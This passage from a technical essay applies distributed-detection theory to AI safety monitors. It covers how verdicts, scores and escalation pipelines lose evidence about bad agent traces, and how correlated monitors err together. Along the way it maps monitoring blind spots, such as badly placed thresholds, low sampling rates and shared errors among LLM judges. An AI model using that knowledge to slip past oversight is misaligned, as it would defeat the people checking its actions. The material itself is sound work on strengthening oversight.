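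Chamberland and Veeravalli use Chernoff information to minimize the overall probability of error, and divergence when the event is rare and its prior probability is unknown. Divergence is also easier to work with when the monitors differ, because the divergences of independent monitors add up and a designer can tune each monitor separately. Chernoff information requires one value of s for the whole group, so the group's Chernoff information can be less than the sum of the monitors' individual values.

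Compression can never raise either measure, because an auditor with the full evidence could always compress it themselves. Suppose one kind of evidence appears in 10% of good traces and 40% of bad ones, and another appears in 10% of both. With s at ½, they contribute √(0.1 × 0.4) + √(0.1 × 0.1), or 0.30, to the sum in the bracket. If the monitor sends the same message for both, they contribute √(0.2 × 0.5), or 0.32, and a larger sum means less information. Merging raises the sum at every s strictly between 0 and 1, unless the two kinds of evidence have the same likelihood ratio, in which case it loses no information. The general theorem is the *data processing inequality*, which Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022) state for a whole family of such measures in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*.

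### Five monitors, calculated exactly

An auditor who receives exact scores from five monitors in the running example is wrong 13.2% of the time. One who receives five verdicts follows the majority and is wrong when at least three monitors are:

10 × 0.309³ × 0.691² + 5 × 0.309⁴ × 0.691 + 0.309⁵ = 17.5%

Seven verdicts lower the error to 13.7%, nearly as low as with five scores. An eighth monitor with the same threshold only adds ties, while nine verdicts lower the error to 11.0%.

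Running the comparison the other way, five verdicts are worth about 3.5 exact scores. That is 70%, slightly better than the 63% that Chernoff information gives for large groups. The figure of 3.5 also holds in two settings closer to an auditor's real problem, if the monitors use the best common threshold for each:

| Setting | Five exact scores | Five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all traces are bad, and all errors count equally | 13.2% errors | 17.5% errors |
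| The false-alarm rate may not exceed 1% | 46% of bad traces found | 32% of bad traces found |
| 1 trace in 1,000 is bad, and a miss is 50 times as harmful as a wasted investigation | 27% of the harm avoided | 14% of the harm avoided |

The last row compares each system with one that never investigates anything. In this row, reporting verdicts avoids only about half as much harm as reporting scores, although verdicts keep the same share of the evidence as in the other rows. When misbehaviour is rare, the auditor needs a lot of evidence before acting, and losing 30% of it leaves many bad traces just below the threshold for acting.

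Under the 1% cap, verdicts work best when each monitor flags 22% of good traces and the auditor requires four flags out of five. If the monitors kept their thresholds at ½, the auditor would have to require all five flags and would find only 16% of the bad traces.

Chernoff information is useful for comparing designs but predicts error rates poorly. With equal priors, the upper limits it gives on the error rate of five monitors are 27% with scores and 34% with verdicts, about twice the true figures. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Deep Learning for Distributed Detection with Low-Bit Quantization*, compared the limit with the exact error for 5 to 20 simulated sensors and found it 1.9 to 3.0 times too high. Chernoff information is more reliable for choosing a threshold. According to Tsitsiklis, thresholds chosen this way give very good results even with about ten sensors.

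### How fine a score needs to be

A score with more levels recovers most of what a verdict loses. For weak signals, where the curves for good and bad traces nearly coincide, the calculation reduces to an older problem in engineering. The share of the evidence that a coarse score keeps is then equal to the share of the variance of x that it preserves. Max, in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, worked out how to place a fixed number of levels so that a normally distributed signal loses as little as possible. With the levels in the best places, the shares are:

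| Levels in the score | Share of the evidence kept |
|---|---|
| 2 (a verdict) | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 8 | 97% |
| 10 | 98% |

Adding a third level, such as "unsure", recovers almost half of what a verdict loses. Going from eight levels to ten adds about one percentage point.

The shares barely change for stronger signals. For curves two standard deviations apart, two levels keep 63% of the Chernoff information, the measure Keshtkarjahromi and colleagues calculated, while four levels keep 88% and eight keep 96%. At a gap of 3.5 standard deviations, which matched the 87% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate of Anthropic's monitor, a verdict keeps 61%.

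The simulation by Guo and colleagues shows the same pattern with a signal that isn't a simple shift. With 20 sensors, the error rate was 4.4% for two levels, 2.5% for four, 2.2% for eight and 2.1% for sixteen, compared with 2.0% for uncompressed readings.

Designers don't have to find the ideal levels. The general guarantee from Pensia and colleagues requires only that each threshold be double the previous one, so one level might cover likelihood ratios from 2 to 4 and the next from 4 to 8. In the weak-signal calculation, a ten-point score with the same steps as the running example keeps 96% if each step doubles the likelihood ratio and 91% if each step triples it.

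Such steps are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. İnan, Kayaalp and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Fundamental Limit of Distributed Hypothesis Testing Under Memoryless Quantization* (2022), where they limited the average length of messages about good cases instead of the number of levels. For fairly long messages, rounding the log-likelihood ratio to equal steps came within about one bit of their theoretical limit.

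All these figures are for one yes-or-no question. If the auditor has to tell many kinds of misbehaviour apart, short messages can greatly increase the number of observations it needs. Pensia and colleagues show that the number of full observations needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. When each observation is reduced to a message of fixed size, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses, even if each sensor picks its rule for what to send after seeing the earlier messages.

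### Badly placed thresholds and bunched scores

The shares in the table assume well-placed levels. A verdict in the running example keeps much less if its threshold is far from ½:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of Chernoff information kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 63% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 31% | 44% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 28% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 18% |
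| 3 | 0.13% | 2% | 6% |

Moving the threshold by half a standard deviation loses little of the information the verdict could have carried, but moving it by one and a half standard deviations loses more than half. With five monitors that each use a threshold of 2, the auditor is wrong 26.5% of the time, not much better than the 30.9% for one monitor with a well-set threshold.

A 1% false-alarm rate is therefore a poor choice for weak monitors whose verdicts an auditor will combine. It makes more sense for a monitor whose flag alone has to justify an investigation.

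Adding levels doesn't help if the cutoffs between them are in the wrong place. Suppose a monitor with a ten-point scale gives a 1 to every trace with x below 2 and spreads the other nine scores over the rest. It gives a 1 to 98% of good traces and 84% of bad ones. However finely it grades the rest, its scores keep at most 29% of the evidence, less than half as much as a verdict with a well-placed threshold. This could easily happen with a severity scale on which most ordinary work counts as "no issue". A monitor that in practice uses only three of its ten scores can keep at most 81% of the evidence, the limit for three levels.

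A designer can check for this with the counts from the conversion to likelihood ratios. In the invented table of 2,000 good and 50 bad traces, the five score bands together carry 0.44 nats. These are the shares that a verdict would keep:

| Flag scores of | Share of the five bands' information kept |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 66% |
| 5 or more | 75% |
| 7 or more | 60% |
| 9 or more | 26% |

The calculation needs only the share of good and bad traces in each band, so a company could do it for every monitor it has already calibrated. The sampling error in those shares carries over to the result, and the calculation can't show what information the monitor lost before it chose a score.

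Dividing the wrong scale into levels can do more harm than using too few levels. In the simulation by Guo and colleagues, the signal could push a reading either up or down, so readings at both extremes were suspicious and those in the middle were not. With 20 sensors, two standard methods that split the readings into high and low had error rates of 13.4% and 14.4%. The new method also used two-valued messages, but it learned to send the same message for both extremes and had an error rate of 4.4%. An AI monitor might face the same problem if both unusually short and unusually long explanations from an agent were signs of trouble. Converting the raw measurement to a likelihood ratio before setting the threshold avoids the problem.

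### When evidence is rare but decisive

The bell curves describe a monitor that nearly always finds some weak evidence. Many monitors may instead find nothing of interest in most traces and occasionally find something conclusive, such as a command that copies credentials to an outside server.

A model of this case, adapted from Pensia and colleagues, has three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Good trace | Bad trace |
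|---|---|---|
| Decisive sign | 0% | 1% |
| Slightly suspicious | 50% | 51% |
| Slightly reassuring | 50% | 48% |

Everything the monitor sees carries 0.0101 nats of Chernoff information. If the monitor flags only the decisive sign, its verdict keeps all of it by this measure. If it flags anything that is more probable for a bad trace than for a good one, it flags 52% of bad traces and 50% of good ones. Its verdict then carries only 0.0002 nats, or 2% of the total, because it doesn't distinguish decisive signs from slightly suspicious ones.

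With equal priors, an auditor would need about 160 independent monitors of the first type to cut the error rate to 10%, or about 4,100 of the second. The gap widens as the decisive sign becomes rarer. If the sign appears in a share ρ of bad traces, the number of monitors required is proportional to 1/ρ for the well-placed verdict and 1/ρ² for the badly placed one.

The bad verdict comes from telling the monitor to flag a trace if it looks more likely bad than good, which is a natural instruction to give a language model. That threshold was the best by Chernoff information in the running example, but here it loses nearly all the evidence. A designer who doesn't know which kind of evidence a monitor finds is safer asking for a score, since an auditor who receives three levels could tell the decisive signs from the rest.

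In practice, no sign is perfectly decisive. If the decisive sign also appears in 1 good trace in 10,000, the total evidence falls by more than half, to about 0.0047 nats. A verdict based on that sign still keeps 98% of the remaining evidence, so the false alarms reduce the evidence far more than compression to a verdict does.

A theorem by Pensia and colleagues limits how much information a verdict with a well-placed threshold can lose, whatever the distribution of the evidence. If the auditor needs n full observations to reach a given reliability, it needs at most on the order of n × log n verdicts. With D possible messages, the extra factor shrinks to the order of (log n)/D, until it reaches a constant. Pensia and colleagues also show that some distributions do lose this much. In the worst cases, the evidence comes in many strengths that all contribute about equally, so no single threshold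 can capture more than a small part of it. The constants in the proof are very large, up to 1,800 in one step, so the theorem doesn't help predict the loss for a particular monitor.

### Reports that pass through several layers

So far every monitor has reported directly to the auditor. In a large organization, reports may pass through other monitors first, and each of those monitors can lose evidence.

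One arrangement is a chain, in which each monitor reads the trace, combines what it finds with the verdict it received, and passes a new verdict to the next. With two monitors, Tsitsiklis points out, a chain is always at least as good as two verdicts sent to an auditor with no evidence of its own. The second monitor can do anything that auditor could have done, and it also has its own evidence in full. But the advantage doesn't last. These are the error rates in the running example when each monitor in the chain passes on its best guess:

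| Monitors | Exact scores sent to the auditor | Verdicts sent to the auditor | Verdicts passed along a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 11.0% | 15.4% |

A long chain does badly because everything the earlier monitors found has to fit into one bit. The bit that reaches the ninth monitor doesn't show whether the eight before it were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split.

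If the strength of any one monitor's evidence is limited, the error in a chain of two-valued verdicts never falls below a certain level, however long the chain. Tsitsiklis states this as a theorem for independent, identically distributed evidence. It would apply to the monitor in the conversion table, whose likelihood ratios run only from 0.13 to 60. Normally distributed evidence has no such limit, so the error can approach zero as the chain grows. But Tay (2008), in *Decentralized Detection in Resource-limited Sensor Network Architectures*, proved a long-standing conjecture that the error always falls more slowly than exponentially. Under some further conditions, it falls hardly faster than a power of the number of monitors.

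The other arrangement is a shallow tree, in which groups of monitors report to supervisors and the supervisors report to the auditor. If the number of layers is fixed, the error still falls exponentially. Tay and Tsitsiklis proved in *Error Exponents for Decentralized Detection in Tree Networks* that if the false-alarm rate is fixed and nearly all members of the tree are ordinary monitors rather than supervisors, the miss rate falls as fast, in the limit, as it would with direct reporting. This holds even if supervisors pass on only verdicts.

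This is because a supervisor with a very large group of monitors can stay silent on almost all good traces and still miss very few bad ones. With m monitors, each with divergence D, its chance of missing a bad trace falls roughly as e^(−mD). Its silence then provides about mD nats of evidence that a trace is good, as much as m separate reports would.

This works only when the groups are very large. Suppose the monitors in the running example send their supervisor exact scores, and the supervisor sends the auditor a verdict. The best verdict keeps 65% of the divergence with 12 monitors in each group and 73% with 100. If the auditor instead wants to minimize all errors, the share of Chernoff information kept falls as the groups grow, from 61% with 12 monitors per group to 55% with 100, and it approaches one half.

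A supervisor can avoid the loss entirely by passing on a total. When the evidence is independent, the total can be the sum of the group's log-likelihood ratios or, if identical monitors send verdicts, the number of flags. A supervisor with 12 monitors could report "9 of 12 flagged" in under four bits. Guo and colleagues prove the equivalent result for coarse scores, where the supervisor must forward the number of monitors that gave each score.

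In AI monitoring pipelines, unlike in these models, later stages can usually reread a flagged trace and recover details that the first monitor left out of its report. They can't do this for traces that never reach them, so the first threshold in a pipeline like Anthropic's limits what every later stage can find.

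## Spending a fixed budget on more monitors or fuller reports

The budget in a sensor network is usually radio bandwidth or battery power. In AI monitoring, producing and reading reports uses the most resources, so the theory's bandwidth limit has to be converted into a limit on those resources before it is useful.

### What bandwidth means for AI monitors

Reviewers' time is usually the tightest limit. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the price of one human judgment of a model's answer at $5, or $50,000 for 10,000 answers. An agent's trace takes much longer to read than an answer. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of professionals in security operations centers experience burnout. Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom (1993), in *A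 Low Communication Rate Scheme for Distributed Detection*, observed that most of the places a detection system repeatedly tests are obviously empty, so reporting on each of them wastes "fusion center attention" as well as bandwidth.

If the auditor is a language model, the closest equivalent to a radio channel is its context window (the amount of text it can process at once). If each score and its trace number take ten tokens, 100,000 of them fill a million tokens. The same number of 200-token summaries would fill 20 million.

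The other costs depend mainly on how many traces the monitors read and how many go further:

- Computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time classifiers for policy violations could add over 20% to the cost of running a model.
- Delay. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. Every extra stage of checking adds to the delay, and GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection.
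- Privacy. A score reveals very little, but a full trace may contain customers' records, and each additional reader is another person or system with access to them.

### Evidence per unit of cost

Chamberland and Veeravalli give a general rule for spending a budget, whatever the budget consists of. Let *a* be the expected cost of one monitor, including its report. If the budget is large and the monitors are independent and alike, the best design provably gives them all the same rule, namely the one with the highest value of

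Chernoff information / a

Spending more on each monitor gives the auditor better reports but fewer of them, and this ratio determines whether the trade is worthwhile. If the auditor uses divergence instead, *a* includes only the cost on good traces. Tay sets the budget the same way, assuming that a system may use more resources in exceptional circumstances. This changes little for AI monitors, since good traces account for nearly all the spending.

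The best-known consequence concerns a budget of R bits. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2003), in *Decentralized detection in sensor networks*, studied sensors that share one channel with a fixed capacity, and the proof takes only a few lines:

1. Write C for the information in one full observation and C₁ for the information in the best one-bit report. R monitors that send one bit each provide R × C₁ in total.
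2. If each monitor sends b bits, with b at least 2, the budget pays for R/b monitors. No report can carry more than C, so the total is at most R × C/b, which is at most R × C/2.
3. If C₁ is more than half of C, the one-bit monitors therefore win, however good the longer reports are.

This *half rule* favours verdicts in the running example, where a well-placed verdict carries 63% of the information. With 12 bits in total, 12 monitors that send verdicts give an error rate of 8.8%. Six monitors with two bits each can't get below 11.0%, the rate for six exact scores, and four with three bits each can't get below 15.9%.

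A badly placed threshold reverses the result. In the running example, a verdict with a 1% false-alarm rate carries only 18% of the information. A four-level score takes two bits and carries 88%, or 44% per bit, so half as many monitors reporting four-level scores would do far better.

If the number of monitors is fixed, the remaining choice is how to divide the bits among them. Tarighati and Jaldén (2015), in *Rate Allocation for Decentralized Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, prove that an even split is optimal by Chernoff information if each extra bit adds less than the one before. The running example meets this condition because the first bit captures 63% of the evidence, the second adds 25 percentage points and the third about 9. Moving a bit from a monitor with three to a monitor with one therefore gains about 16 points. Tarighati and Jaldén also calculated exact error rates for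 six simulated sensors sharing 12 bits, and two bits each gave a lower error rate than every uneven split they tried.

### When running the monitor is the main cost

The half rule counts only what monitors send against the budget, not the monitors themselves. In one of Chamberland and Veeravalli's examples, which makes the same assumption, each sensor relays an amplified copy of its reading, and the budget is total radio power. The less power each sensor uses, the more information the network gets per unit of power, so the best network has as many sensors as possible, all transmitting at low power.

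An AI monitor has to read the trace before it can report anything, and reading is most of the expense. Suppose running a monitor costs as much as sending f bits. The cost of a monitor that reports b bits is then f + b, and these are the shares of the evidence per unit of cost in the running example:

| Cost of running the monitor, in bits | Verdict (1 bit) | Four-level score (2 bits) | Ten-point score (4 bits) |
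|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 44% | 25% |
| 1 | 32% | 29% | 20% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 0.62% | 0.86% | 0.94% |

Verdicts are the best of the three only when f, the cost of running a monitor, is less than the cost of sending about 1.5 bits. The ten-point score is best when f is above about 16 bits. Having a language model read a long trace costs several cents or more, and sending a bit costs so little by comparison that f is enormous. A well-placed ten-point score then buys 1.56 times as much evidence per dollar as a verdict, so a company would need about eight monitors that send verdicts to match five that send scores.

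The general rule still helps to choose between monitors. Chernoff information grows with the square of the gap between the bell curves, so a monitor that costs $0.42 a trace, about ten times as much as the cheapest option priced earlier, has to separate good traces from bad ones by 3.2 times as many standard deviations to be worth its price. If it achieves only twice the separation, ten cheap monitors would beat it only if they were independent, because correlated errors limit what extra monitors can add. Nobody seems to have published information per dollar for real monitors, but a company could calculate it from the tables it uses to convert scores.

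Sensor networks have a similar fixed overhead. Chamberland and Veeravalli point out that a data packet's header is often at least as large as the few bits of evidence it carries, so a sensor that has opened a connection may as well send its observation almost unaltered. A monitor's report also has overhead, since identifying one trace out of 100,000 takes 17 bits. Adding a ten-point score brings the total to 20 bits. The remaining decision is which traces to report.

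### Staying silent unless the evidence is strong

In a *censoring* scheme, sensors send only informative evidence. *Censoring sensors* (Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom, 1996) proves that if sensors are independent and there is a limit on how often they may report, each should stay silent exactly when its likelihood ratio falls in a single interval.

The earlier argument for thresholds, in which each message's expected loss is a straight line in the likelihood ratio L, also helps to explain why there is only one interval. If a monitor can report L exactly, the auditor can respond differently to every value, so the expected loss follows the lowest of many straight lines, which together form a curve that bends only downwards. Enforcing the limit through a penalty on each report adds a straight-line term to this curve, so it still bends only downwards. The expected loss from silence is a single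 straight line with no penalty. A straight line can lie below such a curve only over one unbroken stretch, and the monitor should stay silent there.

In principle, a monitor should therefore report both strong evidence of misbehaviour and strong evidence of innocence. But when nearly all traces are good, reports of innocence use up the budget quickly. Suppose each monitor in the running example may report on 10% of good traces:

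| What the monitor reports | Share of Chernoff information kept |
|---|---|
| The exact evidence x when it is above 1.28 | 56% |
| Only a flag when x is above 1.28 | 51% |
| The exact evidence for the 5% of good traces that look worst and the 5% that look best | 50% |

Reporting only suspicious traces works better because silence is already mild evidence of innocence, and an explicit report of innocence adds little to it. This scheme keeps nearly as much as a verdict with its threshold at ½, which would flag 31% of good traces.

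Rago and colleagues single out the case of a severe limit on reports and an auditor who needs strong evidence to act. *On Bandwidth Constrained Distributed Detection of a Deterministic Signal in Correlated Noise* (Maleki and Vosoughi, 2019) describes the extreme version, in which a sensor sends a single bit when its likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold and otherwise sends nothing. An AI monitor that only raises flags already works like this. *Decentralized Detection With Censoring Sensors* (Appadwedula, Veeravalli and Jones, 2008) instead lets each sensor that reports send a full number. It also considers what to do when the probabilities are only partly known, as they are for AI monitors.

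Censoring saves the auditor's attention but no computing, because the monitor has to read a trace before deciding whether to report it. Tay's version also lets a sensor skip the measurement. Each sensor first uses side information, such as the quality of its position, to decide whether to measure and what to send. For an AI monitor, the side information could be the agent's permissions and the kind of task. Tay proves that when the false-alarm rate must be very low and there are many sensors, each can decide from its own side information alone. Given a fixed list of policies, the best mix usually contains only two. A company might run a thorough monitor on every agent that can change live systems and one that uses less computing on the rest, and adjust the proportions until the budget is used up.

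However, if the side information is a poor guide to where the evidence will be, the monitors will seldom read the traces that matter, as happened with the cyber incidents in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and should choose based on the risk of each deployment instead.

### A day of 100,000 traces

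There is little reason to censor AI monitors' scores, since every monitor can send one for every trace. The limit is on how many traces people can read in full, and choosing which traces to send them is called *escalation*. Suppose a company produces 100,000 traces a day, of which 100 are bad, and its reviewers can read 200. As in the earlier review example, each monitor separates good and bad traces by 2.58 standard deviations. Any second monitor is equally good and independent of the first.

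| Scheme | Traces the second monitor reads | Bad traces among the 200 reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags at a 1% false-alarm rate, and reviewers pick flags at random | 0 | 11 |
| One monitor scores every trace, and reviewers read the top 200 | 0 | 36 |
| A second monitor scores the top 2,000, and reviewers read the best 200 by combined score | 2,000 | 64 |
| The same with the top 5,000 | 5,000 | 70 |
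| Both monitors score every trace | 100,000 | 74 |

Replacing flags with scores more than triples the number of bad traces found, at almost no cost. Running a second monitor on the 2% of traces that the first monitor scores highest gives about three quarters of the gain from running it on everything. At $0.42 a trace, that costs $840 a day instead of $42,000. The first monitor limits the result, because 30 of the 100 bad traces fall outside its top 2,000 and the second monitor never checks them.

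The score of the last trace reviewed each day could help the company decide whether to hire more reviewers. With one monitor, that trace has a likelihood ratio of about 71 and a 6.6% chance of being bad. By stopping at 200 traces, the company is acting as if a miss were only 14 times as harmful as a wasted investigation. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, the earlier threshold of 20 applies, and reviewers would have to read about 770 traces a day.

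Ranking by probability assumes that all traces take equally long to read. If they don't, the auditor should multiply each trace's probability of being bad by the harm it would do, divide by the expected reading time, and start with the highest results. For equal harm, a trace with a 6% chance of being bad that takes 10 minutes to check should come before one with a 20% chance that takes an hour. The rule can go wrong at the end of the day, when a long trace may not fit into the time left.

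*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* applies this kind of reasoning to AI monitors. Its method aims to catch as many misaligned outputs as possible within an average budget that covers both the monitors and the interventions. Given each monitor's cost and performance, the method searches through every possible plan for when to call which monitor, then uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma to choose which outputs to intervene on.

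### Escalation schemes that researchers have tested

According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its real-time classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving heavier analysis for the small share that the check flags. Escalation can therefore save a lot of computation, but these figures don't measure how many violations the light check misses.

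Most controlled tests come from a related field, in which language models judge the quality of text. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a cascade of judges that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. A cheap model judges the pair first, and the system accepts its judgment if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger model. If the last model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no judgment.

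The thresholds come from a calibration set of about 500 comparisons that people have judged. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it gradually. At each step it calculates an upper confidence limit on how often the judge disagrees with people, and it stops before that limit exceeds the target. If new cases resemble the calibration set, the judge provably meets the target with a chosen probability, here 90%.

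On a set of real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. The cascade, which had a target of 80%, agreed with people on 80.2% of the cases it answered, at 21.5% of GPT-4's cost. It met the target in 90.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as the theorem predicts. A cascade without GPT-4 also met the target, at 12.6% of GPT-4's cost, but it answered 68% of the cases instead of 78%.

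The result depends on calibration. When Jung and colleagues took GPT-4's confidence at face value on a set of summaries, GPT-4 met a 90% target in only 42% of runs. A cascade that did the same with all three models never met it. To measure confidence better, they showed each model example judgments from several annotators, asked it to judge as each of them would, and measured how much these simulated annotators agreed.

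A company would have to change this guarantee to use it for monitoring, for two reasons. The cascade left 22% of cases undecided, which would be 22,000 traces a day for 200 review places. The guarantee also covers only overall agreement, so if 1 trace in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that never flags anything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time. An auditor needs a separate limit on the share of bad traces missed, and only known bad traces can establish one. Even if the monitor catches every bad trace in the calibration set, the set must contain at least 22 of them to show with 90% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10%.

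Scores raise a further difficulty because they give a judge more than two options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that guarantees of this kind break down in that case. Its method calibrates each judge in two stages. With ten options, its cascades met a target agreement of 81% in 91% to 95% of runs.

Running the same monitor again is another way to spend the budget. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* divides a fixed number of queries among cases according to how much their scores vary. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so to minimize the largest error, each case's number of runs should be proportional to the variance of its scores. A trace whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points needs four times as many runs as one with a standard deviation of 1. For an auditor who can review 200 traces, extra runs are worthwhile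 only on traces near the cut-off. Extra runs do not reduce the model's bias.

The savings from escalation are well supported, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares JEV, a model that outputs only decisions, with ordinary language models as judges. It checks how much more often the language models repeat JEV's wrong answers than they would if their errors were independent. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A cascade that started with JEV saved money but barely beat the best single judge. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026), which chooses the judges to call under a limited audit budget, warns that once the first judges have answered, models or prompts with different names may turn out to be near copies.

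In the example of 100,000 traces, if the second monitor repeated the first one's scores, the number of bad traces found would stay at 36. Finding 64 requires the monitors to be fully independent, so a real pair of equally good monitors would probably find between 36 and 64.

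## Allowing for monitors that err together or fail

Most of the calculations so far assume that monitors err independently and that all of them work. But AI monitors often err together, since many run on similar models and read the same text, and any software can fail.

### Why thresholds stop being optimal

The proof that monitors should use thresholds relied on conditional independence. Tsitsiklis shows what can go wrong without it, using two monitors that always see the same evidence. The evidence takes one of four values, from 1 (reassuring) to 4 (very suspicious), and each monitor can send only a verdict. The auditor also has some evidence of its own. These probabilities are invented:

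| Evidence | Good trace | Bad trace | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 4 |

Suppose good and bad traces are equally common, and the auditor has its own evidence of one of three kinds. The first kind appears in 50% of bad traces and 20% of good ones, so it multiplies the odds that a trace is bad by 2.5, and the auditor should act on any value of 2 or more. The second appears in 30% of both, which leaves the odds unchanged, and the auditor should act on 3 or more. The third appears in 20% of bad traces and 50% of good ones, which multiplies the odds by 0.4, and the auditor should act only on a 4. The auditor needs to know the exact value because the threshold depends on its own evidence.

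Two thresholds can divide the four values into only three groups. In Tsitsiklis's solution, one monitor flags values 3 and 4, and the other flags 2 and 4. Both monitors flag a 4, only the first flags a 3, only the second flags a 2, and neither flags a 1, so the auditor can identify all four values.

| Rules | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Both monitors use the same threshold | 29.0% |
| The monitors use different thresholds | 27.5% |
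| One flags 3 and 4, the other flags 2 and 4 | 26.0% |

The second monitor's verdicts make no sense on their own, because it flags a 2 but not a 3. They are useful only when combined with the first monitor's verdicts to give a four-level score. An auditor without evidence of its own would need to know only whether the value was at least 3, so one verdict would be enough. In practice, a company with two such monitors should switch one off and have the other send the score.

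Dependence also makes the best rules much harder to find. If evidence comes in 20 kinds and the two monitors are independent, a designer has 441 pairs of thresholds to compare. Without independence, the best rule might flag any subset of the 20 kinds, so there are about a trillion pairs of rules. Tsitsiklis states a theorem that deciding whether any pair reaches a given error rate is *NP-complete*, even when there are only two monitors, they report only verdicts, and the auditor has no evidence of its own. Unless P = NP, no method can then solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows only as a power of the number of kinds of evidence).

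This is a worst-case result. Tsitsiklis suggests that restricting monitors to thresholds may still work reasonably well in practice, and designers can still improve one monitor at a time. But for large networks where the monitors' observations can depend on each other in any way, *Distributed Detection Fusion via Monte Carlo Importance Sampling* (2016) reports little progress on finding good rules.

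Combining verdicts also quickly gets harder as monitors are added. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) notes that the best fusion rule becomes much more complicated with more than two dependent sensors. Nine monitors can produce 512 patterns of verdicts, so to weigh every pattern correctly, the auditor needs 511 probabilities for good traces and another 511 for bad ones. If the monitors erred independently, nine of each would be enough. The auditor can't estimate the 511 probabilities for bad traces from 50 known examples.

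### Modelling the shared cause

Monitors often err together for a reason that someone can name. Chen, Chen and Varshney (2012), in *A New Framework for Distributed Detection with Conditionally Dependent Observations*, add this reason to the model as a hidden variable *w*, chosen so that the monitors are independent once *w* is known:

P(reports | good) = sum over w of P(w | good) × P(report 1 | w) × … × P(report N | w)

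The formula for bad traces is the same with "bad" in place of "good".

For example, suppose 2% of good traces contain a harmless oddity, such as a mass deletion that the user requested. Each monitor flags 40% of these odd traces, 0.2% of other good traces and 87% of bad ones, which gives the familiar false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1 trace in 1,000 is bad, flags from several monitors are worth this much:

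| Monitors, all of which flag the trace | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with shared oddities | Probability that the trace is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 87 | 8% |
| 2 | 7,600 | 240 | 19% |
| 3 | 660,000 | 510 | 34% |

The first flag multiplies the odds by 87, but the second multiplies them by only 2.7 and the third by 2.2. If the oddities fooled every monitor every time, the combined ratio could not exceed 50, no matter how many monitors flagged the trace.

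Xu, Zhu and Chen (2013) point out in *Decentralized Data Reduction with Quantization Constraints* that any form of dependence fits this framework. The framework makes the problem easier only when the hidden variable is simple. If the variable takes a few separate values, the best rules for monitors look much like those for independent ones. In *Tandem Distributed Detection with Conditionally Dependent Observations*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2012) found this for sensors arranged in a chain. A continuous hidden variable requires further conditions.

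A designer can therefore treat the harmless oddity as one more hypothesis. Each monitor sends two ratios, one for misbehaviour and one for the oddity, each measured against ordinary good behaviour. Xu and colleagues prove that a statistic sufficient for the hidden variable is also sufficient for the original question, so these two numbers keep all the information relevant to that question. This works only if somebody knows about the oddity beforehand.

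### The effective number of monitors

When nobody can name the shared cause, a designer can at least measure its effect. Suppose N monitors each report a number x whose random error has variance 1, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so its variance is N + N(N − 1)ρ. The variance of the average is that divided by N²:

[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

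The average of n independent monitors has a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of monitors*:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.25, no number of monitors is worth more than four independent ones.

The formula is exact for the running example if every pair of monitors has the same correlation, whether the trace is good or bad. The auditor's probability of error is then the same as with n independent monitors. For verdicts from real models, the effective number only summarizes how much the errors overlap.

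### How much language models err together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine language models from seven families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. This language-inference task is very different from monitoring agents.

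The nine models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so together the models were worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than about 2.6, and five were already worth 90% as much as all nine. The majority vote was right 72% of the time. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error rates, allowing for some items being harder than others, and their majority vote would have been right 94% of the time.

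Unanimous verdicts were also wrong far more often than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of those, rather than about 0.02%. Weighting the models by their accuracy barely helped. The best single model was as good as the whole panel on this dataset and 6.5 points better on a second one.

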